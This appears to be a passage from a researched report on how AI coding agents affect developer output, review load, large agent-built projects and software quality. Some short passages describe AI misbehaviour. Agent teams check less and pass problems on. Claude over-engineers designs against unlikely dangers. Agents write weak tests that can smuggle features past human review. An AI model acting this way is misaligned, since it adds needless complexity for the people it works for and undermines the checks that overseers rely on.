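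The average developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To find out how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues measured how developers' output changed after they started using it, compared with coworkers whose AI use did not change in the same months. Their main estimate is that a developer's own AI use raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once in early 2026 and could have come from better models, automated review or something unrelated to AI. The full effect of AI is therefore an increase to between about 1.5 and 2.09 times the earlier output.

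The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests for new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total, while those for tests, documentation and tidying grew at about the same rate, so developers were not simply adding routine work.

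Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in projects the company had started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which is too little to distinguish from chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only cause of the difference. AI may therefore help less with large systems, which usually contain a lot of old code.

### Who checked the extra changes

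The company's reviewers could not keep up. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number because the company had more active developers and each produced more. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

The company filled the gap mainly with AI. The share of pull requests that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. For every 100 pull requests before the order, there were 310 by April 2026, and the number with no human reviewer rose from about 11 to about 99. Human reviewers also examined many pull requests less closely. The share of all pull requests with comments from a person fell from 39% to 21%.

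He and his colleagues counted reverts, changes that cancel an earlier change, and found that they made up a slightly smaller share of the total than before. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but weak evidence that AI reviews as well as people do. Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem, and they may fix the problem in another way. A hidden security hole or a clumsy design may not lead to a revert for years, if ever.

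The study shows that a well-funded company can get about twice as many changes through its process if AI does much of the checking. Because He and colleagues did not measure releases or use, we can't tell from it how much more the company's customers received.

Reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% of respondents said they had more pull requests to review after AI-written ones became common in their projects. People with the strongest complaints may have been more likely to respond.

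However, many projects have kept human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the typical rate for AI-written ones was about 8 percentage points lower. The human review rate fell below 30% for developers who ran fleets of agents. Those developers were already unusual before agents, because other people reviewed only about half of their work in early 2024.

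### The trial that found a slowdown

A METR trial is still the best-known evidence that AI slows programmers down, but it tested the tools of February to June 2025. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) repeats the trial's finding that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Random assignment made this stronger evidence about cause and effect than the three large studies, but only for those developers and tools.

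METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI this time, and the 47 new developers finished them 4% faster. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning developers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new ones.

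Becker and colleagues do not trust these figures, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take 10 hours by hand. AI cuts five of them to 9 hours and the other five to 2 hours, reducing the total from 100 hours to 55, a saving of 45%. If the developer submits only the first five tasks to a trial, the trial finds a saving of 10%. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison for the submitted tasks, but those tasks don't represent the developer's whole job.

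The trial also had smaller problems. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off some developers. Some who took part ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, so they could not say how long one task had taken. Becker and colleagues think AI probably sped up the developers by more than the trial found, but the data are weak evidence of how much more.

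### What stronger agents could change

The main objection to the three large studies is that they are out of date. Agents have improved since the spring of 2026, and they now do more of the checking. If this makes checking less of a bottleneck, companies may finish much more software than the studies suggest.

Newer models clearly make some work faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, or the later Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast. Everyone did the same task, so participants could not skew the result by withholding tasks that suited AI. But the pilot tested only one task, and agents are strongest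 on tasks like this one, where a computer can measure the result.

The large studies differ on how much improved models help. Demirer and colleagues found that the gain in commits among early adopters of Claude Code rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. A study by He and colleagues found that AI users at the researchers' company gained no more than other developers after any of three model releases. That result is weak because few developers still worked without AI, and the new models may have helped those developers too, for instance through automated review.

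Activity on GitHub has surged since then. Agents started 110 million pull requests in September 2026, about six times as many as in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), a summary of GitHub's annual report, *Octoverse* (2026). Agents' share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40%. In the year to 30 September, GitHub recorded 34.3 billion commits and 1.3 billion merged pull requests. It also recorded 17.9 billion pushes (uploads of one or more commits), more than in 2024 and 2025 combined.

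The increases still get smaller at later stages. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports that commits grew sixfold in a year and merged pull requests fourfold. In Willison's figures, new projects only doubled over a similar period. These totals cover the whole site, so they reflect new users as well as higher output per person. The 30% rise in releases was measured before most of this surge, and releases may have risen further since. But the surge alone is poor evidence of a further rise, because the earlier studies also found large rises in activity alongside small rises in finished work.

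According to the fitted model, agents that only write code faster can increase releases by at most about 9%, so any larger gain has to come from agents that also test, review and release software. The company He and colleagues studied had made some progress towards this by April 2026, and Spawn has gone further, with agents that release their own changes.

Anthropic is a later test case because it has some of the strongest agents and uses them for most of its reviewing. METR spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration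 to AI assistance.

Doubling the pace of a whole research programme is a much larger gain than the earlier studies found in releases or completed tasks. But Anthropic merged about twelve times as many changes per day in September as in May, so most of the increase in coding activity did not turn into faster progress. The comparison is rough, because the two figures cover different periods and progress in AI also depends on computing power. Outsiders also cannot check much of the estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

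Company-wide averages also hide large differences between people. He and colleagues found that the heaviest quarter of AI users opened about three times as many pull requests after adopting AI as in the month before, relative to colleagues who never used it. The lightest users gained nothing. Some heavy users may have had more work to do. Even so, a small team that organises all its work around agents may finish several times as much as before, and averages for ordinary companies would not show it.

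## Large systems built by a few people with AI agents

In 2026, small groups used coding agents to build a compiler, a web browser, a system for storing a company's code, an imitation of Amazon's cloud services and an online game. These projects are the best evidence that a few people can now build systems that once needed many people. But most of the evidence comes from the builders, and four of the five projects belong to companies that sell coding agents.

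### Two experiments from early 2026

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini describes having 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler. He designed the tests and the working environment, and the agents wrote the code without supervision. They produced 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000 in AI usage. The compiler can build the Linux kernel for three kinds of processor, but on one of them, x86, it relies on GCC, the standard free compiler, for the 16-bit code that starts the system. COCOMO, Boehm's cost model from 1981, estimates that a program of that length would take 25 person-years even in its easiest class, while $20,000 would pay a programmer for only a month or two.

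The agents finished the compiler in two weeks, but programmers have little reason to use it. According to teaching slides from UT Austin, the programs it produces are less efficient than those from GCC with optimisation turned off. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes a review of the code by Chris Lattner, who created Clang, a widely used C compiler. Lattner called it "a competent textbook implementation", like the work of a strong team of undergraduates.

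Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in agents, had hundreds of agents at a time work on a new web browser for close to a week. They wrote more than a million lines of code. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, found that the browser displayed Google's home page mostly correctly, but with badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. The agents used trillions of tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies charge. Even at $1 per million tokens, each trillion would cost $1 million. Wilson Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, writes that Cursor never intended the browser for outside use and expected its code to have flaws.

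Both teams chose products that other people had already defined in great detail. Carlini's agents could compare their compiler with GCC, and public standards define how a browser should display a page. Willison had predicted that somebody would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029. He called the existing conformance test suites, which check whether a browser follows those standards, "the cheat code".

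Cursor was more cautious with code that its customers depend on. Agents spent over three weeks replacing the user-interface toolkit in its product, with 266,000 additions and 193,000 deletions. The new version passed early automated checks, but Cursor said it still needed careful review.

### Scion, a replacement for Git

Anthropic's project is stronger evidence, because the whole company now depends on the result. Its engineers kept their code in Git, which normally gives every user a full copy of the code and its history. Anthropic's history had grown to almost 100 gigabytes, and automatic testing alone fetched the code about 25 million times a day. *Anthropic's Scion* (Newman, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it ran several hundred extra copies of the repository to cope with this.

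A team of seven built a replacement called Scion and moved the company to it in five months, about three person-years of work. According to Anthropic (2026), the team also built a code-review tool, a code search tool and a system for controlling who can change what during the same period. Scion needs one two-hundredth of the processing power and memory that the extra copies of Git needed, and automatic tests now fetch code in seconds instead of minutes.

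Newman compares this with a similar project at Google, which had a larger team and took over four years. Google had a harder job, though. Its engineers had used their old system for so long that 300 tools relied on it when the project started, according to Graphite, which makes code-review software. More programs that needed the old system kept turning up during the move. Agents could have written replacement code for those programs quickly, but somebody would still have had to find the programs first.

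Scion's builders also reduced the work they had to do. They assumed that every user would always be online, which is true of AI agents, so they left out Git's support for offline work. InfoQ's *How Anthropic Redesigned Source Control for AI-Driven Development* (2026) describes this omission as the main sacrifice in the design. Scion stores its data in Google's database and other ready-made services, so the team didn't have to solve the hardest problems of keeping data safe.

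In *An outsider's perspective on Scion and Mononoke*, typesanitizer, a programmer who works on the same kind of system at Databricks, found that Scion had copied part of its design, the way it represents changes, from Mononoke, whose code Meta has published. Anthropic credited Mononoke only after another programmer had complained publicly. Scion is still an achievement, since WhatsApp's engineers also built on other people's work, but the three person-years leave out the design work done at Meta over several years.

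The seven people had to guide Claude's design choices as well as approve what it wrote. When the team had Claude look for flaws in its own work, it sometimes responded to unlikely dangers by proposing needlessly complicated designs. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "skilled engineers needed to steer Claude away from over-engineering". Less experienced engineers might have accepted these designs, leaving the company to maintain the added complexity.

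Anthropic's merged changes reportedly rose from about 2,500 a day in May to over 30,000 in September, but the September figure seems to describe the busiest day. The company's chart, which Willison reproduces, shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. The growth in a typical day's changes was therefore probably closer to sevenfold than twelvefold.

### AWS Emulator, a copy of 200 services

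Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out more than 200 computing services, such as storage and databases. Programmers who test their programs on AWS itself need an account and have to pay. In November 2026, Amazon released AWS Emulator, a free program that imitates these services on the programmer's own computer. Goldberg (2026) writes in *How we built the agents that built AWS Emulator* that the emulator's team has neither written nor reviewed any of its code.

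Goldberg got the idea from Carlini's compiler. AWS already had a formal description of each service, and agents could use the real AWS to find out how a service should behave. Goldberg gave Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, three instructions:

1. Write tests for a service.
2. Correct the tests until the real AWS passes them.
3. Build an imitation that passes the same tests.

For example, one AWS service passes messages between programs. When a program collects a message, the service hides it from the others for a set time so that two programs don't both act on it. An agent that misunderstood this rule would write a test that the real AWS failed, and would have to correct the test before using it. Sivasubramanian (2026), in *AWS Emulator and the engineer's job when agents write the code*, explains that any test the imitation then fails points to a gap in it. People don't have to decide the right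 behaviour, because the real AWS already defines it.

Kiro produced a passable copy of the message service in 15 minutes and a rough copy of the rest of AWS over a weekend. On Monday, Goldberg's team started using the copy to test its own software. Making it reliable enough for customers took much longer, and most of the engineers' effort went into guardrails for the agents. According to Willison, the project received 29,684 commits in its first three weeks, or about one a minute.

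The emulator still doesn't fully imitate AWS. It passed 66 of the 72 checks that patricet ran shortly after its release, and patricet had trouble using it with Terraform, a common tool for setting up cloud services (*AWS Emulator, hands-on*, 2026). EconoTimes' *AWS Launches AI-Built Emulator for Local Cloud Application Testing* (2026) reports Amazon's warning that the emulator doesn't reproduce AWS's security controls. A program without permission to read a customer's file might therefore pass its tests on the emulator but fail on the real AWS.

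The emulator also avoids much of what makes AWS hard to build. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Emulator for Local Testing of 200+ Services by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that the emulator keeps its data in the memory of one computer. The real services must protect the data of huge numbers of customers when machines and networks fail. Sivasubramanian recalls working on one such service about twenty years ago. His team simulated its surroundings in great detail and removed most of the faults that depend on the exact order of events, but they found different problems when they ran it on real servers.

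### Spawn, a game with few staff and a large bill

Spawn is a game whose players change its world by describing what they want. Nobody had written a specification for it. Its AI agents release updates every hour and find most of the work for them in error reports, logs and players' requests. An AI character in the game also reports faults that players run into, and the affected player usually gets a fix within the hour. Jacob Sansbury, who runs the company, says this became possible only with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026.

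The agents can't compare the game with an older version that works properly, so they rely on noticing and undoing mistakes. They can reverse a faulty change in 30 seconds, and the company breaks things on purpose to check that the recovery works. This suits a game, but an online shop that reversed faulty code just as quickly would still have to find and refund any customers it had charged twice.

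According to Willison, the agents use more than $3 million worth of tokens a month, 30 times the company's payroll. The payroll must therefore be about $100,000 a month, enough to pay six or seven people $15,000 each.

A small team isn't necessarily cheap. For every dollar Spawn pays its staff, it spends $31 in total. At the same average pay, people would be cheaper than agents unless the job needed more than about 200 of them, 31 times the present staff. If tokens cost a tenth as much, the threshold would fall to about 27 people, or four times the staff. Two hundred people would also have to coordinate and probably couldn't fix most faults within an hour, so the company may think the speed is worth the money. But investors can't keep paying for this indefinitely unless the game earns a great deal.

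By contrast, Carlini's compiler cost $20,000, far less than any team of programmers would have. An agent that can test its work against a fixed standard can stop when the work passes, but Spawn's agents never finish because players keep asking for more.

### How the five projects compare

| | Something to copy | In real use | Age and upkeep by early December 2026 | Cost of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
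| C compiler | C standard, tests and GCC | No | Ten-month-old experiment | Very low |
| Browser | Public web standards and tests | No | Eleven-month-old experiment | Very low |
| Scion | Git's functions and parts of Meta's design | Yes, across Anthropic | Several months | High, but within one company |
| AWS Emulator | Formal descriptions and the real AWS | Yes, for testing | On release for less than a month | Misleading test results |
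| Spawn | Nothing comparable | Yes, by players | About six months of largely autonomous work | A broken game, usually for a short time |

The first column explains much about how closely people had to watch the agents. In *Agentic software development hypothesis* (2026), AWS engineer Marc Brooker proposes that any coding task with a complete specification will become trivial. The emulator came closest to having a complete specification, and its team could stop reading the code altogether. Scion had to do much of what Git did, but its builders still had to choose which of Git's functions to drop and which complications to reject.

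When people depend on a system, checking its replacement can take more effort than writing it. In autumn 2026 Anthropic rewrote the program through which customers' software reaches Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the new program's central part in about a week, but customers may rely on odd behaviour that no test covers. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes using the old program to check the new one, with teams of agents tracking down the differences.

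All five projects are less than a year old, so it is too early to judge their maintainability. The compiler Naur described took about ten years to decay, and the programmers who damaged it presumably thought each change was reasonable. Agents may keep a codebase in better order than those programmers did, or they may add small inconsistencies much faster.

### Coordination among the agents

When seven people do the work of a much larger team, they have far fewer colleagues to talk to. But their agents still have to divide the work and make the parts fit together, and in both early experiments this went badly at first.

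Carlini's agents did well while they had hundreds of separate tests to pass, because each agent could work on a different failure. Then they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was a single huge test. All 16 hit the same fault, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so they achieved no more than one agent would have. Carlini had to notice the problem and find a way to divide the work. He had GCC compile most of the kernel and the new compiler only a few files at a time, so that each agent could look for faults in different files.

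Cursor first let its agents organise themselves as equals through a shared file. According to Plushcap's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a summary of the company's account, this led to bottlenecks and made the agents avoid risks. Cursor then introduced a hierarchy in which some agents planned and assigned tasks, others carried them out without considering the wider project, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether the job was done. This let hundreds of agents change the same code with few conflicts.

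Cursor had thus given some agents the role of managers, which cost tokens instead of salaries and can read another agent's work in seconds. In Liang's model of team size, everyone on a team has to integrate their colleagues' extra output with their own. If agents do most of that work, as they did in the browser project, people have less of it to do than the model assumes, and a small team can handle a bigger system.

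AWS Emulator needed less coordination to begin with. An agent copying the message service can mostly ignore the one copying a database, just as people writing different Linux drivers can mostly ignore each other. Building 200 fairly independent services is a lot of work, but that work is easier to divide than the work of building one program of the same length in which every part affects the others.

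Teams of agents also sometimes act less safely than a single agent. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) studied this problem on software and consulting tasks and found that much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team checked less, and more often ignored a problem or passed it on. Letting them chat as a group or criticise each other's work did not reliably help, but putting one agent in charge of safety or having a coordinator publish safety rules did.

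This fits the earlier finding that Windows components with one clear main author tended to fail less often. Spawn makes one agent responsible for each incident. Making one agent responsible for the resulting program may therefore help more than adding agents to check it, and somebody has to choose that agent.

Some coordination between people seems to disappear. Raida and Hou examined 25,264 pull requests written by agents and found that in most cases only one developer handled the request. Many of these requests may come from personal projects that never had a second developer. In a company, having one developer handle each request would save time, but only that person would have looked at the change.

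People also had to deal with the load that coordination puts on shared tools. Anthropic needed Scion because its agents fetched and changed code faster than Git could handle. The company expects demand to keep growing because its engineers and agents produce more code every time it removes a bottleneck.

### Which large systems these cases cover

The five projects are strong evidence that a few people can copy a well-defined product, even a very big one, if agents can test the copy automatically. A lot of valuable software fits this description, including compilers, databases with a standard query language, and programs that must behave like an older version of themselves. The copy may still be worse than the original. Carlini's compiler passed a very demanding test but produced slow programs, because the test didn't measure speed.

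Scion adds the case of a tool that engineers built for their own company. It goes considerably further than the experiments, because a serious failure could stop thousands of changes a day. But the builders understood their users' needs unusually well, since the heaviest user was Claude and the rest were colleagues, and they could drop support for working offline without a long negotiation. They also had one of the strongest models in the world and worked for the company that makes it, so they may have used far more AI than an ordinary company could afford.

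Of the five, only Spawn is a new product for the public that agents largely maintain. It is good evidence for games and other software whose users will tolerate an hour of problems, but most online shops and all hospitals need more reliable software.

As with the famous small teams from before AI, failures are harder to find than successes. Nobody knows how many groups of seven tried something as ambitious as Scion and gave up, so its success shows that such a project is possible but is weak evidence of how likely another team is to succeed.

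These teams have not built anything comparable to HealthCare.gov. None of them had to satisfy dozens of government agencies and companies by a legal deadline, or protect the personal data of millions of people. Agents could now write most of the website's code in weeks, but they could not have tested it against requirements that CMS had not yet settled.

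## Whether AI-assisted software is better or worse

Code in ordinary projects tends to get more complex after a team adopts coding agents, and companies that use more AI record more defects. But agents have also made it much easier to test software thoroughly, search it for security holes and even prove that it cannot crash. Whether software gets better depends on how much of this checking teams do. The answer also depends on whether a study measures how tidy the code is or how well it works for users, since tangled code can work perfectly, while serious bugs, such as charging a customer twice, can occur in tidy code.

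### How the code changes

In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) compared 518 open-source projects that had begun to accept pull requests from agents, mostly in the spring and summer of 2025, with similar projects that had not. They used SonarQube, which analyzes code without running it, to count warnings about patterns that often cause trouble and to score complexity. The complexity score rises with every branch and loop, and rises faster when one is inside another.

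Complexity rose by 35% in projects where agents were the first AI tool, and by 43% in projects that already used AI-equipped code editors. Warnings rose by 18% in the first group and 19% in the second, though the 19% rise is not statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues adjusted for the size of the codebase, because bigger programs have more complexity and more warnings.

Projects that were new to AI at least got faster, with 36% more commits. Those that already had AI editors made only 3% more, so their code became more complex with almost no gain in speed. The result for this second group is less reliable, however, because its code was already unusually complex two months before it started using agents.

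GitClear, which sells tools for measuring code, analysed 623 million code changes made between 2023 and 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) reports that duplicated code rose by 81%, and code that hides errors without dealing with their cause rose by 47%. If the online shop has five copies of the code that calculates a refund, a programmer who corrects one may miss the other four. Work on code more than a year old fell by 74%. GitClear's figures suggest that most teams have not used AI to tidy old code, although optimists expected this to become worthwhile once coding took less effort.

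In *AI-Assisted Coding*, flamehaven points out that GitClear did not separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed in those years. Agarwal and colleagues had a comparison group and found no clear rise in duplication. Both results could be right, because GitClear examined changes and Agarwal and colleagues examined whole codebases. Suppose a project has 100,000 lines, 10% of them duplicated, and adds 10,000 lines with a duplication rate 81% higher. The overall rate rises only from 10% to 10.7%, which is easy to miss.

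*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) comes closer to measuring maintainability, using a controlled experiment. It gave AI models the same programming task twice, once on top of a person's change and once on top of an agent's version of that change. The models more often did worse when they built on the agent's version. Standard measures of maintainability explained little of the difference. The clearest sign of it in the code was that the agent's version behaved slightly differently from the human one, in ways that its tests had not caught.

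The experiment covered only two changes in a row, and AI models made the second one, so it doesn't show how people would have handled that change. But it is a reason to treat complexity scores with caution. Agents may be damaging code in ways SonarQube cannot detect, and some of the problems it reports may be harmless.

### Defects and failures in use

The most alarming figures come from companies' own records. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* covers 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. It compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest AI use. Faros sells software for monitoring and controlling coding agents, so it benefits when managers worry about them.

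| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Large features completed per developer | +66.2% |
| Defects per developer | +54% |
| Defects per pull request | +28.7% |
| Incidents per month | +57.9% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |

The summary of Faros's report gives a 54% rise in defects per developer, while Faros advertises the report with a 28% rise per pull request. Its 2025 report found a rise of only 9% per developer, but in a different set of companies, so the jump from 9% to 54% doesn't show that AI-written code got worse.

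The two defect figures for 2026 are consistent with each other. A developer who merges 16.2% more pull requests, each with 28.7% more defects, produces about 50% more defects. But the pull requests were also 51.3% larger. Dividing 1.287 by 1.513 gives 0.85, which suggests that defects per changed line fell by about 15%. By the same method, defects per large feature fell by about 7%. These estimates are rough, since Faros may not have measured everything in the same teams, but they suggest that developers who use more AI produce more defects mainly because they produce more software.

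The incident figures, which count outages, security breaches and other failures in use, are inconsistent. If incidents per pull request more than tripled while monthly incidents rose by 58%, teams must have merged less than half as many pull requests as before. But Faros found that each developer merged more, so the two figures probably come from different groups of teams. Faros also presented the larger figure as a tripling of the probability that a merged change would cause an incident, although its *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the figure is "a ratio, not a probability".

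The monthly figure is more reliable, and a 58% rise is serious. But teams mostly used AI more as time went on, so the comparison also includes the effects of other changes, such as growth in the number of customers. Faros reported only statistically significant results, so any measures that stayed much the same are missing.

DORA, a research programme at Google, has surveyed software teams about the stability of their releases, measured by how often a release fails or needs an urgent fix. In 2024 it found that a 25% rise in AI use was associated with a 7.2% fall in stability, according to *The Hidden Costs of Coding with Generative AI* (2026). Teams that used more AI also delivered less. By 2025 such teams were delivering more, but their releases were still less stable, Díaz, Gayoso and colleagues note in *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026).

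DORA's evidence comes from survey answers and correlations, so it cannot show that AI caused the failures. But Google, which runs DORA, sells AI coding tools and has little reason to exaggerate their faults. Two sources with opposite interests therefore both report more failures with heavier AI use.

Security has been slow to improve. Veracode, which sells security testing, gave coding tasks to more than 100 models. Flamehaven reports that 56% of their answers were secure, compared with about 55% in Veracode's previous report. The average includes weak models, but the best one reached only 68%. Endor Labs later tested a stronger model on different tasks, and most of its solutions were insecure.

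### Testing with random inputs

Programmers usually test software by choosing an input and stating the right output. For example, an order for $90 in three instalments should produce three payments of $30. These tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of.

In randomised testing, or fuzzing, a computer generates the inputs and the tester states rules that must always hold. For the shop, the computer would generate thousands of sequences of orders, payments and returns, and check after each step that no customer had paid more than the price or been refunded more than they had paid. When a sequence breaks a rule, the computer saves it so that developers can reproduce the fault.

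Suppose one random sequence in 100,000 triggers a particular fault. The probability that *n* sequences all miss it is

(1 − 1/100,000)^*n*

Ten thousand sequences would miss the fault 90% of the time. A million would miss it about once in 22,000 attempts.

Even a million successes cannot show that a program has no faults. After *n* sequences without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in *n* such sequences would fail. This bound applies only to the kinds of sequence the computer generates. If it never generates a sequence in which a customer changes currency between instalments, it will not find a fault in how the shop handles that change. It will also miss any fault that breaks no stated rule.

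Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes how Centaur, a processor company that competed with Intel, relied on this method long before agents existed. Centaur had about 20 designers, 20 test engineers and 1,000 machines that ran tests day and night. Around 800 of the machines ran new random tests, and the rest repeated tests that had found faults. Engineers wrote almost no tests by hand and reviewed each other's work only when somebody wanted a second opinion. Luu says the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible defect a year.

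At Centaur, everyone spent about 10% of their time only looking for faults, and half the staff spent the other 90% testing. Testing therefore took about 55% of the company's effort (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5).

Luu thinks the same approach can make it safe to release agents' code without human review. The evidence is mostly one engineer's experience, and a company making Intel-compatible processors has an unusually clear standard to test against. Luu rejects the second objection, having since used the method on every kind of software that people said it would not suit, but gives no defect rates for those projects.

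Agents make randomised testing much easier to start. Luu finds that a test generator written by an agent exposes real faults in most projects within minutes. Dennis Snell, a programmer who tried the method with a colleague, found faults in the three biggest web browsers and in the HTML specification.

Without expert guidance, though, agents write poor tests. Em Chu, a compiler engineer quoted by Luu, describes their standard as "thorough enough to smuggle a feature through human code review". The random test generators they write also leave out basic variations that a person would include even in a hurry. A team that lets agents write both the code and the tests may therefore see every test pass without learning much about whether the code works.

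Luu's remedy is to learn from the faults that customers find. At Luu's workplace, agents turn customers' complaints into proposed fixes and try to add tests that would have caught the faults. People still review the fixes and so far know of no case in which the agents reported a fault that wasn't there.

### Choosing how many defects to keep

Agents can also look for faults by reading code. Lawson writes in *You can just choose how many bugs you want now* that they will find as many in a complex system as a developer asks for, including subtle ones that people had missed for years. Finding faults now takes little effort, but fixing them still takes work because somebody has to decide whether each fix is worth the added complexity and the risk of breaking something else. The number of defects that remain now depends largely on when the team chooses to stop finding and fixing them.

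A company that uses agents to search for faults will record more of them even if its software is no worse, so a rise in recorded faults in Faros's figures does not necessarily mean that quality fell. But more searching does not explain a rise in incidents, which are failures that happened in use.

Lawson doubts that software in general has become more polished since AI coding began, and Luu runs into more defects now than a decade ago. These are impressions, but both think agents could greatly improve software. Lawson thinks the reason is that companies still reward visible new features more than preventing faults, which fits a market where buyers can't judge reliability.

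Repeated rounds of fixing can also damage the code. Lawson compares agents to the ancient astronomers who corrected each error in their predictions by adding another small circle to a planet's orbit. Agents add a special case for every fault and rarely find a simpler design that would make those special cases unnecessary. A program can therefore end up with fewer defects but be harder to maintain, which would be consistent with the rising complexity that Agarwal and colleagues found.

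Security audits by AI models also produce false alarms. Luu recounts that Snell spent a day sorting through security reports that Anthropic had produced with its Mythos model and sent to Snell's employer. Some described real weaknesses, but many were worthless. Luu did not have this problem with a weaker model after having separate agents try to reproduce each fault and some of them argue against it.

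Suppose an audit produces 200 reports, of which 50 are real. If each check lets through 95% of the real ones and 30% of the false ones, three independent checks leave about 43 real reports and 4 false ones. The maintainer reads 47 reports instead of 200, but never sees 7 of the real ones. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so in practice more false reports would get through. That may be why Luu got better results from agents with different roles than from asking the same question repeatedly.

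### Proving that a program cannot crash

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to cover cases that testing could never reach. Suppose the shop keeps two totals for each order, *paid* and *refunded*, and wants to be sure it never refunds more than the customer has paid.

1. Both totals start at zero, so the rule holds at the beginning.
2. A payment only increases *paid*, so it cannot break the rule.
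3. The program issues a refund only if the new total of refunds would be no more than *paid*, so a refund cannot break the rule either.

The rule therefore holds after any sequence of payments and refunds, however long.

Proofs about real programs are far longer. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) cites seL4, the core of a small operating system, which took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify. Few companies could justify that much work.

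AI models suit the work of writing proofs because their mistakes do little harm. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that a small program, the proof checker, examines every step and rejects an invalid proof, and the model then tries again. So nobody has to read the proof or trust the model that wrote it.

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes such verification as practical for software that could never have justified years of expert effort. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines.

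The project started from existing random tests, which ran each library on many inputs and looked for crashes. Claude had to prove that the same test programs would not crash, misuse memory or fail their own internal checks on any input smaller than 64 megabytes. There are 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs of just eight bytes, so a computer testing a billion a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

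A program with a fault cannot be proved correct, so attempting the proof also exposed faults. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found hundreds of faults that random testing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a security hole in libexpat, a library for reading structured text.

The comparison with seL4 makes the new proofs look better than they are. The seL4 team proved that their code did what its specification required, which is a much stronger result than proving that a program doesn't crash, because a program that never crashes can still give wrong answers.

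The proofs also cover only 239 entry points to the libraries (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026), and they assume a simplified model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. Most servers and desktop computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering the whole run of one x86 program. Experts had guided AI models to produce the proof.

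Stronger proofs are possible when somebody has already defined the right behaviour. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a method of compressing data, follows its published standard. The shop could prove that it charges every instalment exactly once, if it first defined what "exactly once" means when a bank's reply gets lost. But, as Brooks noted, a proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong.

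### Why some teams get better results

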